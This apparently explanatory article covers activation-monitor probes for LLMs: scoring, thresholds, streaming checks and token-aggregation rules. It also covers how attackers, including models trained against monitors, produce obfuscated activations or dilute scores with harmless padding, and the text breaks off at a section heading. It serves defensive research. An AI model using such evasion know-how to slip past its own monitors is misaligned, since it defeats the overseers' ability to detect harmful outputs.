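# Hardening activation monitors against obfuscated activations: aggregation, randomization and secrecy

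## What activation monitors measure and who tries to evade them

An activation monitor is a detector that uses a large language model's activations, the internal numbers the model computes while handling a request. The monitor converts these numbers into a score and raises an alarm if the score indicates something harmful, such as help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Developers use it alongside the more familiar text classifier, a separate model that judges the written prompt or response.

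A model can sometimes produce harmful output while an activation monitor scores its internal states as harmless. Such states are called obfuscated activations. Proposals for hardening monitors against them include scoring the response as well as the prompt, combining scores over many tokens and layers, using several different probes, choosing among monitors at random, and keeping part of the monitor secret. Each proposal is easy to justify if the attacker doesn't know about it, but an adaptive attacker, who knows how the defence works and designs the attack around it, is a harder test.

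### From tokens to a score

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It represents each token as a list of numbers, called a vector, which passes through a stack of layers. Each layer adjusts the vector based on earlier tokens and passes the result to the next layer. These vectors are the activations. In Llama-3-8B, a small open model used in much of the research, each vector holds 4,096 numbers and there are 32 layers, so a conversation of 1,000 tokens produces 32,000 vectors.

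The vectors carry a lot of information, but people can't read it from the raw numbers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built a tool at Anthropic that translates them into prose. One language model describes an activation, a second tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone, and both are trained to make the reconstruction match the original closely. The descriptions included user traits, such as occupation, that the context only implied. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, they also showed the model treating some conversations as tests when its written output never mentioned a test.

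Most activation monitors use something much simpler, a probe: a small classifier that developers train on activations to detect one property. The simplest is the linear probe, whose whole calculation is

score = w·x + b

Here x is the activation, w is a list of weights, one for each number in x, and b is a constant. The dot means multiplying each number in x by its matching weight and adding up the products. Suppose activations had only three numbers, with w = (0.5, −1, 2) and b = −1. The activation (2, 1, 1.5) would score 1 − 1 + 3 − 1 = 2. If the developer has set the alarm threshold at 1, this activation raises an alarm.

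To set the weights, a developer collects harmful and harmless texts, runs them through the model, stores the activations, and adjusts w and b until the harmful texts score high and the harmless ones low. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) do this at a single layer near the middle of the model. They then map the score to between 0 and 1 before comparing it with the threshold, which makes it easier to read without changing the order of cases. An even cruder method subtracts the average harmless activation from the average harmful one and uses the difference as w. In both methods, w is a direction in the space of activations, and the score measures how far a given activation lies along it.

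Every token has its own activation, so a conversation yields many scores, which an aggregation rule combines into one. The simplest rule is to take the average. A monitor consists of one or more probes, an aggregation rule and a threshold.

### Why developers use them

Activation monitors are attractive mainly because they are cheap to run. The model already computes its activations to write its answer, so a probe adds only its own multiplication and addition. Running a second language model over every conversation is far more expensive, and Kramár and colleagues note that it could double the cost if the second model is about as capable as the first. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, 2025) reports that at Anthropic, using the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku to screen requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet adds about 25% to the computing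 cost. For a linear probe it gives an illustrative figure of 0.1%, because the real one depends on confidential details of the model. On the paper's test data, the better probes performed about as well as a dedicated classifier 2% of the main model's size.

Another hope is that activations are harder to disguise than words, since they come earlier in the process that produces the output. Recent models have made the need for activation monitoring more pressing. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down, which leaves less evidence for monitors that rely on written reasoning.

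Google has deployed probes in the public versions of Gemini to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. These requests are hard for any monitor to detect because they can look very much like a security engineer's ordinary work. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), from Anthropic, describes a system that screens all traffic with a linear probe and sends anything suspicious to a second stage, which combines a probe with a text classifier.

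OpenAI monitors its own models' behaviour as well as users' requests. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as "Layer 0" of its internal monitoring, ahead of a model-based reviewer and two further layers of automated investigation. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, the company tunes these probes to miss as little as possible and accepts the resulting false alarms. It also sends the next layer a random 5% of the traffic that the probes don't flag. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026), a Spanish-language account of the same system, OpenAI takes this sample because it is still assessing whether the probes detect unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour. Some of the most sensitive workloads, including its frontier reinforcement learning runs, skip the probes and go straight to the reviewer.

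None of these companies relies on activations alone. Anthropic also runs production monitors that grew out of its work on translating activations into text, but Lindsey's December 2026 update describes these monitors as not yet reliable enough to be a primary defence.

### Thresholds and false alarms

At a given threshold, a monitor's recall is the share of harmful cases that raise an alarm, and its false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that do. Raising the threshold lowers both, so recall is hard to interpret without the corresponding false positive rate. When discussing attackers, it is often more convenient to use the evasion rate, which is the share of harmful cases that raise no alarm at a stated false positive rate, or one minus recall.

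Because almost all traffic is harmless, even a low false positive rate can produce far more false alarms than true ones. Suppose 100 of a million conversations are harmful, and a monitor with 90% recall catches 90 of them. At a false positive rate of 1%, it also flags about 10,000 harmless conversations, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. Reviewing each alarm for five minutes would take more than 800 hours in total. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, there are about 1,000 false alarms, and about one alarm in twelve is real.

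| False positive rate | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | about 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 90 | about 1,000 | 8% |
| 0.05% | 90 | about 500 | 15% |

The last row is close to what Anthropic aims for. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues ran their full system in the background on real traffic, where it flagged 0.05% of conversations, against 0.38% for the company's earlier classifiers. A flag rate counts true alarms as well as false ones, but when harm is this rare it almost equals the false alarm rate. Kramár and colleagues at Google also prioritise avoiding false alarms. They choose a threshold by minimising a weighted mix of the two kinds of error, with the heaviest weight on false alarms on ordinary traffic.

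The false alarm rate a developer can tolerate depends on what an alarm triggers. If an alarm blocks the user's answer, even a rate of 0.1% will annoy many customers. If it only sends the conversation to a more careful and more expensive check, the first monitor can raise many more false alarms, which is why OpenAI can tune its first layer as it does.

Research papers usually report recall at a false positive rate of 1%, which is ten or twenty times higher than the rates in Anthropic's work. Raising a monitor's threshold to lower its false positive rate cannot increase recall, so recall at 1% is an upper limit on the same monitor's recall at 0.1%. In *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses*, the central work on evading activation monitors, Bailey, Serrano and colleagues (2026) also use the 1% rate, and they caution that a small change in the false positive rate changed recall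 greatly in a few of their tests.

### Obfuscated activations

Bailey and colleagues define an activation as obfuscated against a monitor if the monitor gives it a low score even though the thing it should detect is clearly present. If a strange prompt scores low but the model then refuses or writes nonsense, the attacker has gained nothing, and a fair test would leave that case out of the evasion rate. The definition is relative to a particular monitor because activations that one monitor scores as harmless may set off another. Most of the hardening proposals try to exploit this.

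Obfuscated activations can exist if many different internal states lead to the same harmful behaviour, because a probe trained on some of those states may miss the rest. If harmful output always required the activation to point in one particular direction, a linear probe along that direction would be impossible to evade, since anything that lowered its score would also stop the behaviour.

A linear probe can give very different activations the same score. In the three-number example above, (2, 1, 1.5) and (0, −3, 0) both score exactly 2. A probe on a vector of 4,096 numbers measures one direction and ignores 4,095 others. This does not prove that evasion is possible, because the model might still need the direction that the probe measures. Experiments have to test whether it does.

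Monitors can still recognise the activations from ordinary jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to comply with requests it would otherwise refuse. Bailey and colleagues tested probes that had not been trained on any jailbreaks, and the better designs still caught more than 90% of successful attempts for the typical type of jailbreak, at a 1% false positive rate. When attacks explicitly targeted the monitor, however, recall could fall from 100% to 0% while the model still complied with about 90% of harmful requests. Retraining the monitor on past evasions did not fix this, even after more than 70 rounds. The researchers found no clear sign that a much longer process would eventually favour the defender, though they do not rule it out. Their explanation is that models can represent the same concept, and carry out the same behaviour, through a broad range of activations.

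Other results are more encouraging for the defender. Some probe designs held up better than others, and evading the monitor made the model less accurate at a complex task, writing SQL database queries. The 2026 version of the paper calls this loss of accuracy an "obfuscation tax". It is uncertain how widely it applies. The loss was evidently small for the harmful requests in the main experiments, which mostly call for a passage of prose. It may be larger for a long cyberattack, which seems closer to the SQL task because it has many steps that must all work, but one task is weak evidence for a general rule.

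Adding a text classifier alongside the activation monitor makes evasion harder. An attacker who can only write prompts must then find a single text whose wording passes the classifier, whose activations pass the probe, and which still gets a useful answer from the model. These requirements can conflict because the model computes its activations from the wording, so a change that satisfies the classifier also shifts the probe's score, possibly toward detection. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues found that probes and text classifiers pick up partly different signals, and that the two together can be more robust than either alone.

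Disguising the text also makes the model perform worse. In the same work, two disguises of the kind that had got past Anthropic's earlier classifiers cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of very hard science questions from 74.2% to 49% and 32.3%. The researchers were worried by the gap between the two results, because it suggests that an attacker who keeps looking may find a disguise that reduces accuracy less.

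### Five kinds of attacker

Whether a monitor "works" depends heavily on what the attacker knows and can reach. Five cases cover most of the research.

The weakest attacker tries to get past the model's own training and ignores the monitor. This attacker may rephrase a request twenty times after twenty refusals. Many encouraging results for activation monitors come from this setting. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, for instance, took some of their test prompts from people who had been attacking other models and didn't know about the probes. They say that direct attack could change the ranking of monitoring methods, and that probes might suffer more than separate classifiers because probes sit inside the model under attack.

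A more serious attacker knows the monitor's design and builds a surrogate, a copy or imitation to practise on. The design is often public. Google and Anthropic, for example, have both published the formulas for their probes. But the attacker doesn't have the actual monitor, with its exact weights and threshold. *Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking* (2026) calls this the "no-box" setting. It counts an attack as adaptive if the attacker tests it on a monitor of the same family while constructing it and uses the result. The more closely the surrogate resembles the original, the more dangerous this attacker is. A key is a secret random value that fixes how one particular monitor behaves, and its purpose is to reduce that resemblance.

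An attacker who can query the real monitor can test prompts against it instead of guessing how it will respond. On a commercial service, the attacker may only see whether each prompt is blocked. In a research setting, the attacker can sometimes read the exact score, which is far more informative. Bailey and colleagues found that access to scores, without the model's weights, was enough for partial evasion. The watermarking paper excludes attackers who can query the monitor from its scope.

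The human testers whom Anthropic paid to attack its newest system were closer to the commercial case. They spent more than 1,700 hours, and none found one method that drew out answers to all eight target questions in as much detail as an unguarded model would give. This is good evidence for the system as a whole, and it also supports the first-stage probe, because an attack that evaded the probe would never have reached the text classifier behind it. But the probe only had to pass suspicious conversations to that classifier, so it could flag far more traffic than a monitor that blocks answers by itself. Kramár and colleagues, writing about Gemini, are more pessimistic, stating that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive attacks.

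An attacker with white-box access has the full weights of the model and the monitor, and so has everything the defender has except control of the live system. This kind of access matters when a company hosts a model whose weights are public, or when weights leak and an attacker uses them to practise attacks before trying them on the hosted version. Someone who runs a private copy can simply leave the monitor out. Researchers also use white-box access as a worst case. A monitor that withstands white-box attacks should withstand weaker ones too, but a failure doesn't show how the monitor would perform against someone who can only send prompts.

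The last attacker is the model itself, if its own training has taught it to evade monitors, with no outsider needed. This case matters most for monitors like OpenAI's, which are meant to detect misbehaviour by the model. In tests on such models, *LLMs Learn to Evade Latent Monitors from Prior Feedback Alone* (2026) found that refitting the monitors to the changed model raised recall only from 4% to about 15%, and that recall reached 98.6% only when the defender already had confirmed examples of the evasion to train on.

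## Reading the prompt or the response as it is written

An activation monitor can score a request before the model answers, score each token of the answer as it appears, or score the answer once it is complete. Scoring later provides more evidence, but by then the monitor can prevent less of the harm.

### Three moments to check

A prompt monitor usually reads only the activation at the last token of the prompt. Because activations draw on earlier tokens, this one can summarize the whole request. If the monitor raises an alarm at this point, the user sees nothing harmful. But the monitor has to predict what the model will write, so it may flag a request that the model would have refused anyway, or miss one whose meaning only becomes clear when the model starts working on it. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham and colleagues found some attacks that got past a prompt check but became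 detectable once the model began to respond.

A monitor that waits for the finished response has the most information, including whether the model complied. But Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Kelp* that most chat services show text while the model is writing it, so the user may have read the whole answer before the check happens. The service can avoid this by holding the answer back, but then the user waits.

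*SentGuard* (2026), which describes a monitor that checks one sentence at a time, gives formulas for the delay. If the model needs T seconds to write an answer and each check takes D seconds, a single check at the end makes the total T + D. Pausing to check after each of M sentences makes it T + MD. Checking each sentence while the model writes the next one makes it T + D again, provided a check takes less time than writing a sentence. The average response in the *SentGuard* tests has 160 tokens in 16 sentence-sized pieces, and a check takes 36 milliseconds. At an illustrative 50 tokens per second, the three totals are 3.24, 3.78 and 3.24 seconds. With overlapping checks, the user can see the first sentence after about a quarter of a second, instead of waiting 3.24 seconds for a single check at the end.

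A streaming monitor scores each token as the model generates it, so it has only the prompt and the answer so far. According to *FreoStream* (2026), this missing context makes streaming monitors block sensitive but harmless answers and do worse against jailbreaks. A streaming monitor can cut an answer off but cannot take back words the user has already seen. Anthropic's commercial service works this way. Its developer guide *Handle streaming refusals* explains that since the Claude 4 models, an answer can stop midway with the stated reason "refusal".

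How much harmful text gets through depends partly on the monitor's speed. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) measures that speed by dividing the monitor's time per decision by the model's time per token. If the ratio is below 1, the monitor decides before the service would show the next token. If it is between 1 and 2, roughly one extra token gets out. Probes are easily fast enough. The one Li and colleagues built adds 0.42 milliseconds per token to a model that takes about 22 milliseconds per token, a ratio of about 0.02.

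Most of the delay comes from waiting for enough evidence. *PGuard* (2026), which describes a streaming monitor from Alibaba, reports that 86.3% of the unsafe responses the monitor detected triggered an alarm within the first 10% of the text. The figure excludes unsafe responses that the monitor missed.

A monitor can also raise the alarm too early. For *NExT-Guard* (2026), human annotators marked the first harmful token in 300 responses. Two existing monitors, both trained on token-by-token labels, tended to fire before that point, which suggests they were reacting to sensitive keywords. Stopping a harmful answer early does no damage, but firing this early will also cut off harmless answers that begin in a similar way. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), written by the developers of one of those monitors, reports better timing on their own data. In nearly 86% of cases, the first flagged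 token fell inside the sentence that human annotators had marked as unsafe. Flagging the right sentence is easier than flagging the right token, and each team's test favoured its own monitor, so the size of the problem is unclear.

| When the monitor reads | What it has to go on | What it can still prevent | Harmful text already shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last prompt token | The request | The whole answer | None |
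| Each token of the answer | The request and the answer so far | The rest of the answer | A few tokens to a few sentences |
| Finished response | The request and the whole answer | The whole answer, if the service held it back; otherwise only what follows | None if held back; otherwise all of it |

A service can monitor both the prompt and the response. The *PGuard* monitor classifies the prompt before the answer starts and then keeps scoring during the answer, with separate thresholds for the two stages.

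### Why the response should be harder to disguise

A model computes each word of harmful instructions from its activations, so those activations must contain whatever determines the next step, even if the prompt looked harmless. At the last prompt token, they only need to contain enough information to begin the answer, and many harmful answers begin much like harmless ones. An attacker therefore has to make only one activation look harmless to evade a prompt monitor. Evading a response monitor requires doing this for hundreds of activations, or at least for their average, while the model still produces the right words.

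An experiment by He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, supports the first part of this argument. They trained a probe on a model that handled ordinary text, then taught the model five letter-level ciphers and applied the same probe to encoded conversations without retraining it. They measured the chance that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, which is 50% for a monitor that guesses. This rose from about 60% before the model learned the ciphers to 98.85% afterwards, close to the 99.90% for plain text. The probe evidently picked up what the model understood rather than how the text was spelled. However, these ciphers disguise text from a reader, and nobody designed them to lower the probe's score.

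Also, the argument shows only that the activations must contain the harmful content, not that they must contain it along the one direction a linear probe measures.

Bailey and colleagues found that attacks that evaded response monitors also evaded prompt monitors, but not the reverse, and that with white-box access even the response monitors failed. The argument predicts this one-way transfer, which suggests that the response is harder to disguise than the prompt, though the white-box result shows that attackers can still disguise it. For a developer who already monitors responses, a prompt monitor can still save time and stop some answers before they start, but it may add little against an attacker who has already beaten the response monitor.

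Evidence about attackers who can only send prompts comes from text classifiers rather than probes. Anthropic's earlier system used one classifier for the prompt and another for the response, which it read without the prompt. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the pair with a single classifier that reads the response alongside the prompt, then paid people to attack both systems. The attackers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts against the old system and 2 in 226,000 against the new one, so the rate roughly halved. Four of the weaknesses in the old system worked on all eight target questions, and these took 27 hours to find on average. Only one weakness in the new system did so, and it took 100 hours to find. The new rate is very uncertain because it is based on only two finds, and the systems protected different Claude models. Still, the attackers were adapting to the defences,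 and the combined classifier seems to have made their work harder.

### A probe that scores every token

The probe in *Constitutional Classifiers++* applies the same idea to activations. At each token, it joins the activations from all the model's layers into one long vector and applies the usual linear formula. A positive score suggests harm. Scores for single tokens are noisy, so during training the researchers replace each one with the average of the latest 16. Suppose a harmless chemistry answer contains one alarming word that scores 8, while the 15 tokens before it score −1 each. The average is (8 − 15)/16, or about −0.4, so the word does not count as harmful. If 16 tokens in a row each score 1.5, the average is also 1.5, and the passage counts as harmful.

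Averaging delays the alarm a little. If harmless tokens score −2 and harmful ones score 4, the average first rises above zero at the sixth harmful token. With a threshold above zero, the alarm comes even later.

Training such a probe is awkward because each training example has one label for the whole exchange, but the probe has to make a prediction at every token, before the exchange is over. For example, two exchanges might open with the same harmless paragraph, after which one turns harmful. Later text can't affect earlier activations, so the activations in the opening are identical, but one copy is labeled "harmful" and the other "harmless". If training weights every token equally, the best the probe can do is predict a 50% chance of harm throughout the harmless opening.

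Cunningham and colleagues deal with this by changing the loss, which is the penalty that training tries to reduce. They give each token a weight that grows exponentially with its averaged score:

weight of token t = e^(average score at t) / (sum of e^(average score) over all tokens)

The weights in an exchange add up to one. Suppose a harmful exchange has 100 opening tokens with an average score of −3, followed by 20 tokens with an average score of 3. Each later token has about 400 (e⁶) times the weight of an opening token. The opening makes up 83% of the tokens but only about 1% of the weight, so the probe can score it as harmless while adding very little to the loss. The loss on this exchange would be about 2.5 with equal weights and is about 0.09 with the new weights.

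The same rule heavily penalizes mistakes on harmless exchanges. If an exchange labelled harmless received those scores, the 20 mistaken tokens would carry 99% of the weight. This suits a streaming monitor, because a single false alarm cuts off the rest of the answer. The probe also can't avoid the penalty on harmful exchanges by scoring every token low, because the weights still add up to one and the loss would still be large.

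In use, the probe replaces the 16-token average with a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, mainly because this requires storing only one number.

To find out which parts of the design mattered, the researchers tested variants on about 7,000 exchanges from human attackers whose work had not appeared in the training data. They set each variant's threshold to refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot use. The probe with neither averaging nor weighting let through the most attacks. Adding either one helped, and adding both helped most, with about 1.4% of attacks succeeding. A window of around 16 tokens worked best, ahead of no averaging and much longer windows. Two alternative losses, based on the highest score so far, also did worse.

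These comparisons are better evidence of detection than of resistance to adaptation, because they used a fixed collection of attacks that were not designed to evade this probe. The researchers also counted an attack as stopped if the alarm came at any point in the answer, even near the end, which they acknowledge may make the results look too good.

He and colleagues, some of whom work at Anthropic, point out that the highest-scoring tokens dominate the loss. The probe can therefore learn to rely on a few telling words and raise false alarms when biologists or chemists use them in ordinary work. Their version bases the decision on several windows and penalises isolated peaks in harmless exchanges. At a 1% false positive rate, it increased recall by about 36% relative to strong earlier streaming probes. The gain was more modest on chemistry tests with Llama-3.1-8B, where a summary measure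 that emphasises low false positive rates rose from 78.9% to 81.7%, and results varied by one to three points between training runs. The new probe still struggled with long professional conversations full of technical terms, and the researchers did not test it against attackers who knew about it.

*PGuard* addresses the labelling problem differently, by labelling separate segments of each response, which gives more precise information but takes more work. *From Judgment to Interference* (2025) describes a monitor that learns token scores and whole-response verdicts together. The method assumes that harmful tokens occur only in harmful responses.

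Li and colleagues assume that a harmful response starts harmless and ends harmful. They train their monitor to treat the first ten tokens as harmless and to give the last ten the label of the whole response, and they penalise scores that jump around or fall back in between. They measure performance with F1, which combines recall with the share of alarms that are real and runs from 0 to 1. On one dataset, a monitor trained only on the final token achieved an F1 of 0.84 when judged at the end of the response, but only 0.51 when any token could trigger the alarm. With the new loss and the same architecture, the two figures were 0.85 and 0.83, so the loss can make a large difference to how well a monitor judges text in progress.

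### What a short window misses

Some designs read only the beginning of the response. Mitra (2026), in *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot*, proposed a probe that averages the activations of the first five generated tokens. If the probe's score is too high, the system stops the model and shows a refusal. The original version, from June, reported tests on seven open models with 7 to 31 billion parameters. Mitra then tested two of them against attacks adapted to the probe. The probe caught most of these attacks on Llama-3.1-8B but almost none on Mistral-7B.

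In November 2026, Mitra added a notice that errors in the evaluation code had left the experimental results unsupported, so neither the success on Llama nor the failure on Mistral can count as evidence.

One theoretical point still holds despite the notice. Some defences decide whether to act by comparing activations at one layer with a reference set of harmless ones. Such a defence cannot detect an attack whose activations fall inside the reference set. Moving the check from the prompt to every token of the response gives the monitor more activations to compare but doesn't remove this limitation. The point is close to true by definition, and it doesn't show that a useful attack of this kind exists for any given model.

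A short fixed window is also weak for reasons independent of Mitra's experiments. Five tokens barely cover a polite opening, and the monitor receives nothing after them. Li and colleagues' training method treats the first ten tokens as harmless even in harmful responses. If that is roughly right, a five-token probe mostly detects signs that harm is coming, such as a willing tone. Those signs may be reliable in ordinary attacks, but an attacker who knows the window's length only needs the model to look harmless for that long.

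Li and colleagues provide some indirect evidence by comparing their own monitor, which could stop the response at any token, with SafeDecoding, a defence that changes how the model chooses its words. They observed that SafeDecoding affected only the first one or two tokens. Without any defence, 16.5% of responses were harmful, compared with 14.4% with SafeDecoding and 2.0% with their monitor. The two defences differ in other ways too, so the number of tokens each one covers may not explain the whole gap.

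### Many checks on one response

Monitoring the whole response creates more opportunities for false alarms. Suppose a monitor makes 500 checks during an answer, each with a 0.01% false positive rate, and suppose the checks are independent. The chance that a harmless answer triggers at least one alarm is

1 − 0.9999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 4.9%

That is about 49,000 false alarms in a million harmless answers. Bringing the rate down to 0.1% per answer would require a false positive rate of about two in a million for each check.

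Real checks are correlated, because two neighbouring 16-token averages share 15 scores and a harmless conversation about toxins tends to stay on that subject. If all 500 checks always agreed, the false positive rate per answer would be 0.01%, the same as for one check. The true rate is probably between 0.01% and the 4.9% that independent checks would give, but we can't work out where from the rate for single checks alone.

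The developer therefore has to set the threshold using whole responses. One way is to run the monitor over many harmless responses, record the highest score in each, and choose a threshold that only one in a thousand of those scores exceeds. Cunningham and colleagues' 0.1% refusal rate likewise counts exchanges rather than tokens. A prompt monitor makes one check per exchange and a streaming response monitor makes hundreds, so a fair comparison gives both the same false positive rate per exchange. The streaming monitor will usually need a higher threshold to achieve this, which offsets some of the advantage it gains from seeing more text.

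Repeated checking hurts some monitors much more than others. In tests by Li and colleagues, ShieldHead, an earlier streaming monitor, had an F1 of 0.59 when judged on the final token and 0.33 when any token could raise the alarm. A few monitors improved, including the text classifier LlamaGuard3, which went from 0.48 to 0.56. Extra checks add false alarms but also give a monitor more chances to catch harm, so they can improve the overall score of a monitor that was missing a lot of it.

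Developers can reduce the problem by requiring more evidence or checking less often. The monitor in *From Judgment to Interference* stops the model only after flagging a minimum number of tokens. The *PGuard* monitor can report a score every ten tokens instead of every token. If the checks were independent, going from 500 checks to 50 would cut the false positive rate in the example from 4.9% to 0.5%. The actual reduction is probably much smaller, because the skipped scores mostly resemble the ones that remain.

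Published results can be hard to compare for the same reason. *PGuard* uses a score every ten tokens in its accuracy tests, but a score at every token for its finding that most alarms come in the first 10% of the text. Versions of its monitor also stopped between 2.3% and 2.8% of harmless text responses on average, far above the 0.05% flag rate of Anthropic's full system. To block answers by itself at a rate that low, the monitor would need much higher thresholds and would catch less.

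Longer exchanges are also more likely to trigger a false alarm, because the monitor checks more tokens. In the data that He and colleagues used, exchanges about biological and chemical weapons averaged about 3,000 tokens, against about 300 for a more general set. If the check on each token independently had a 0.01% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one would be 3% for the shorter exchanges and 26% for the longer ones. Correlation between checks would lower both figures, but a threshold set on short chats could still produce far too many false alarms on long technical conversations. The harmless responses used to set the threshold should therefore be about as long as the ones the monitor will check.

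## Combining scores over tokens

A harmful request can be a few words inside a very long prompt. Whether a monitor catches it depends heavily on the aggregation rule, which combines the token scores. A rule that gives every token equal weight can miss a short harmful passage, while a rule that responds to any single token can flag harmless text because of one alarming word.

### Seven rules and a worked example

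As an example, suppose a monitor scores two texts of 1,000 tokens each, one harmful and one harmless. In the harmful text, 20 consecutive tokens in the middle score 4 and the other 980 score −1. In the harmless text, a single token, perhaps part of a toxin's name, scores 4.5 and the other 999 score −1. In the formulas below, s_t is the score of token t and n is the number of tokens.

The cheapest rule uses only the last token:

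score = s_n

Both texts score −1, because the passage and the alarming word come earlier. The example puts this rule at a slight disadvantage by treating each score as fixed. In a real model, the last activation depends on all the earlier tokens, so it may still contain a little information about the harmful passage.

The mean gives every token the same weight:

score = (s_1 + s_2 + … + s_n) / n

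The harmful text scores (80 − 980)/1,000 = −0.9 and the harmless one −0.99. The harmful text correctly scores higher, but ordinary variation between texts would easily hide a difference of 0.09.

The maximum ignores everything except the highest score:

score = largest s_t

Now the harmful text scores 4 and the harmless one 4.5. Any threshold low enough to catch the first will also flag the second.

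An exponential moving average smooths the scores before taking the maximum. At each token it mixes the new score with the previous average:

E_t = α·s_t + (1 − α)·E_(t−1), starting from E_0 = 0

score = largest E_t

The constant α, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly old scores fade. With α = 0.5, the average is −1 just before the harmful passage, rises to 1.5, 2.75 and 3.4 over its first three tokens, and is almost exactly 4 by its end. In the harmless text, the average peaks at 0.5 × 4.5 + 0.5 × (−1) = 1.75, so a threshold of 3 separates the two texts.

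Attention weighting replaces the plain mean with a weighted one, and the probe learns the weights:

score = (e^(r_1)·s_1 + … + e^(r_n)·s_n) / (e^(r_1) + … + e^(r_n))

Here r_t measures the relevance of token t and, like s_t, is a learned function of the token's activation. Suppose r is 5 for the harmful tokens and the alarming word, and 0 for everything else. Each token with r = 5 then has e⁵, or about 148, times the weight of a token with r = 0. The harmful text scores 2.8 and the harmless one −0.3. Kramár and colleagues give a method that updates the result with each new token, without storing or rereading earlier ones.

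They also introduced a rule called MultiMax. A MultiMax probe has several heads, each of which is a separate set of learned weights that can respond to a different sign of harm. Each head contributes its highest score from anywhere in the text:

score = (largest s_t for head 1) + (largest s_t for head 2) + …

With one head this is the ordinary maximum, so the two texts again score 4 and 4.5.

The last rule takes the mean of every stretch of, say, ten consecutive tokens and keeps the highest:

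score = largest (s_(t−9) + … + s_t) / 10

The harmful text scores 4 because some windows lie entirely inside the passage. The best window in the harmless text scores (4.5 − 9)/10 = −0.45.

| Rule | Harmful passage of 20 tokens | One alarming word |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | −1 | −1 |
| Mean | −0.9 | −0.99 |
| Maximum | 4 | 4.5 |
| Moving average (α = 0.5), then maximum | 4 | 1.75 |
| Attention, 148 times the weight | 2.8 | −0.3 |
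| MultiMax, one head | 4 | 4.5 |
| Maximum of ten-token means | 4 | −0.45 |

### How harmless text hides a harmful passage

An attacker can lower the mean score by adding harmless text, without disguising the activations in the harmful passage. With the scores in the example and a threshold of 0, the 20 harmful tokens keep the mean above the threshold only if the whole text is shorter than 100 tokens.

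With attention weighting, this problem appears only in longer texts. In the 1,000-token text, the score stays above 0 if each harmful token has more than about 12 times the weight of an ordinary one. In a 900,000-token text, each harmful token needs more than 11,000 times the weight. At the ratio of 148 used above, the longer text would score −0.98, close to the score of a text with no harmful passage.

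Because the formula contains an exponential, r only has to rise from 2.5 to 9.3 to produce the larger ratio. But if a probe is trained only on short texts, nothing in its training pushes r that high.

Adding text before or after the passage can't lower the maximum score or the best ten-token mean, and the moving average depends almost entirely on the last few tokens. An attacker has to put harmless tokens inside the passage to dilute these scores. If harmful and harmless tokens alternated, the ten-token mean would drop from 4 to 1.5 and the moving average would peak at 2.3. This would be much harder in practice, since the request still has to make sense to the model. The inserted tokens also might not score −1, because their activations reflect the harmful words around them too.

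The last-token rule gives the end of the text far too much influence. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (Sadhu, Sengupta et al., 2026) audited detectors that check text against written rules, such as limits on how long a company may keep personal data. The paper's own probe read the last token. A small change at the end of the text reversed the probe's classification of 72.4% of the violations it had caught, while a comparable change at the beginning made almost no difference. A simple word-count model, which ignores word order, changed its classification in only 3.4% of cases.

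### How long texts produce false alarms

Rules that resist dilution tend to raise more false alarms as the text grows, because the problem of repeated checks also arises within a single prompt. Suppose the scores of harmless tokens are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 1. Each token then has about a 0.003% chance of scoring above 3. A harmless text of 1,000 tokens has about a 3% chance of containing at least one such token, and a text of 900,000 tokens would contain about 28 on average.

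Averaging over ten tokens reduces the standard deviation from 1 to about 0.32. A threshold of 0.27 then has the same 0.003% false-alarm rate per window as a threshold of 3 has per token. Neighbouring scores are correlated in real text, so the gain is smaller, but averaging should still allow a lower threshold.

A moving average with α = 0.5 covers a much shorter span, with 94% of its weight on the latest four tokens. In the example, one alarming token raises it to 1.75, but two in a row would raise it to 3.1 and three to 3.8. A long chemical name can easily take up three tokens.

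Squeezing each score into the range from 0 to 1 before averaging limits how much a single token can raise the average. Cunningham and colleagues did this in their 2025 work at Anthropic, while the formula in Kramár and colleagues' paper uses the raw scores. A raw score of −1 becomes 0.27 after squeezing, so a single token among ordinary ones can raise the average to 0.63 at most, compared with 0.98 for the harmful passage. Raw scores have no such limit, so one token scoring 10 would raise the average to 4.5, above the harmful passage's average.

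MultiMax can flag a text that has no suspicious passage, because its heads' highest scores may come from unrelated parts of the text. Suppose each of ten heads gives ordinary words −0.1, but in a long harmless text each head gives 0.5 to one word, a different word for each head. The heads' scores for any single word add up to at most 0.5 − 0.9 = −0.4, but the MultiMax score is 10 × 0.5 = 5.

Some designs combine windows with attention, which loses some of the windows' protection against isolated words. If the alarming word in the example has 148 times the weight of its neighbours, its ten-token window scores 4.2 instead of −0.45. The window still limits how much harmless text can dilute a passage, but whether it suppresses a single word depends on the probe's learned weights.

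He et al. try to limit the effect of isolated words by averaging the eight highest-scoring 16-token windows instead of using only the highest. However, the windows overlap, so a single high-scoring word appears in 16 of them and can account for all eight. The harmless text in the example scores −0.66 under either rule. Any advantage over ordinary window averaging therefore probably comes from training the probe with this rule and from the separate penalty on isolated peaks.

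### Google's tests on Gemini

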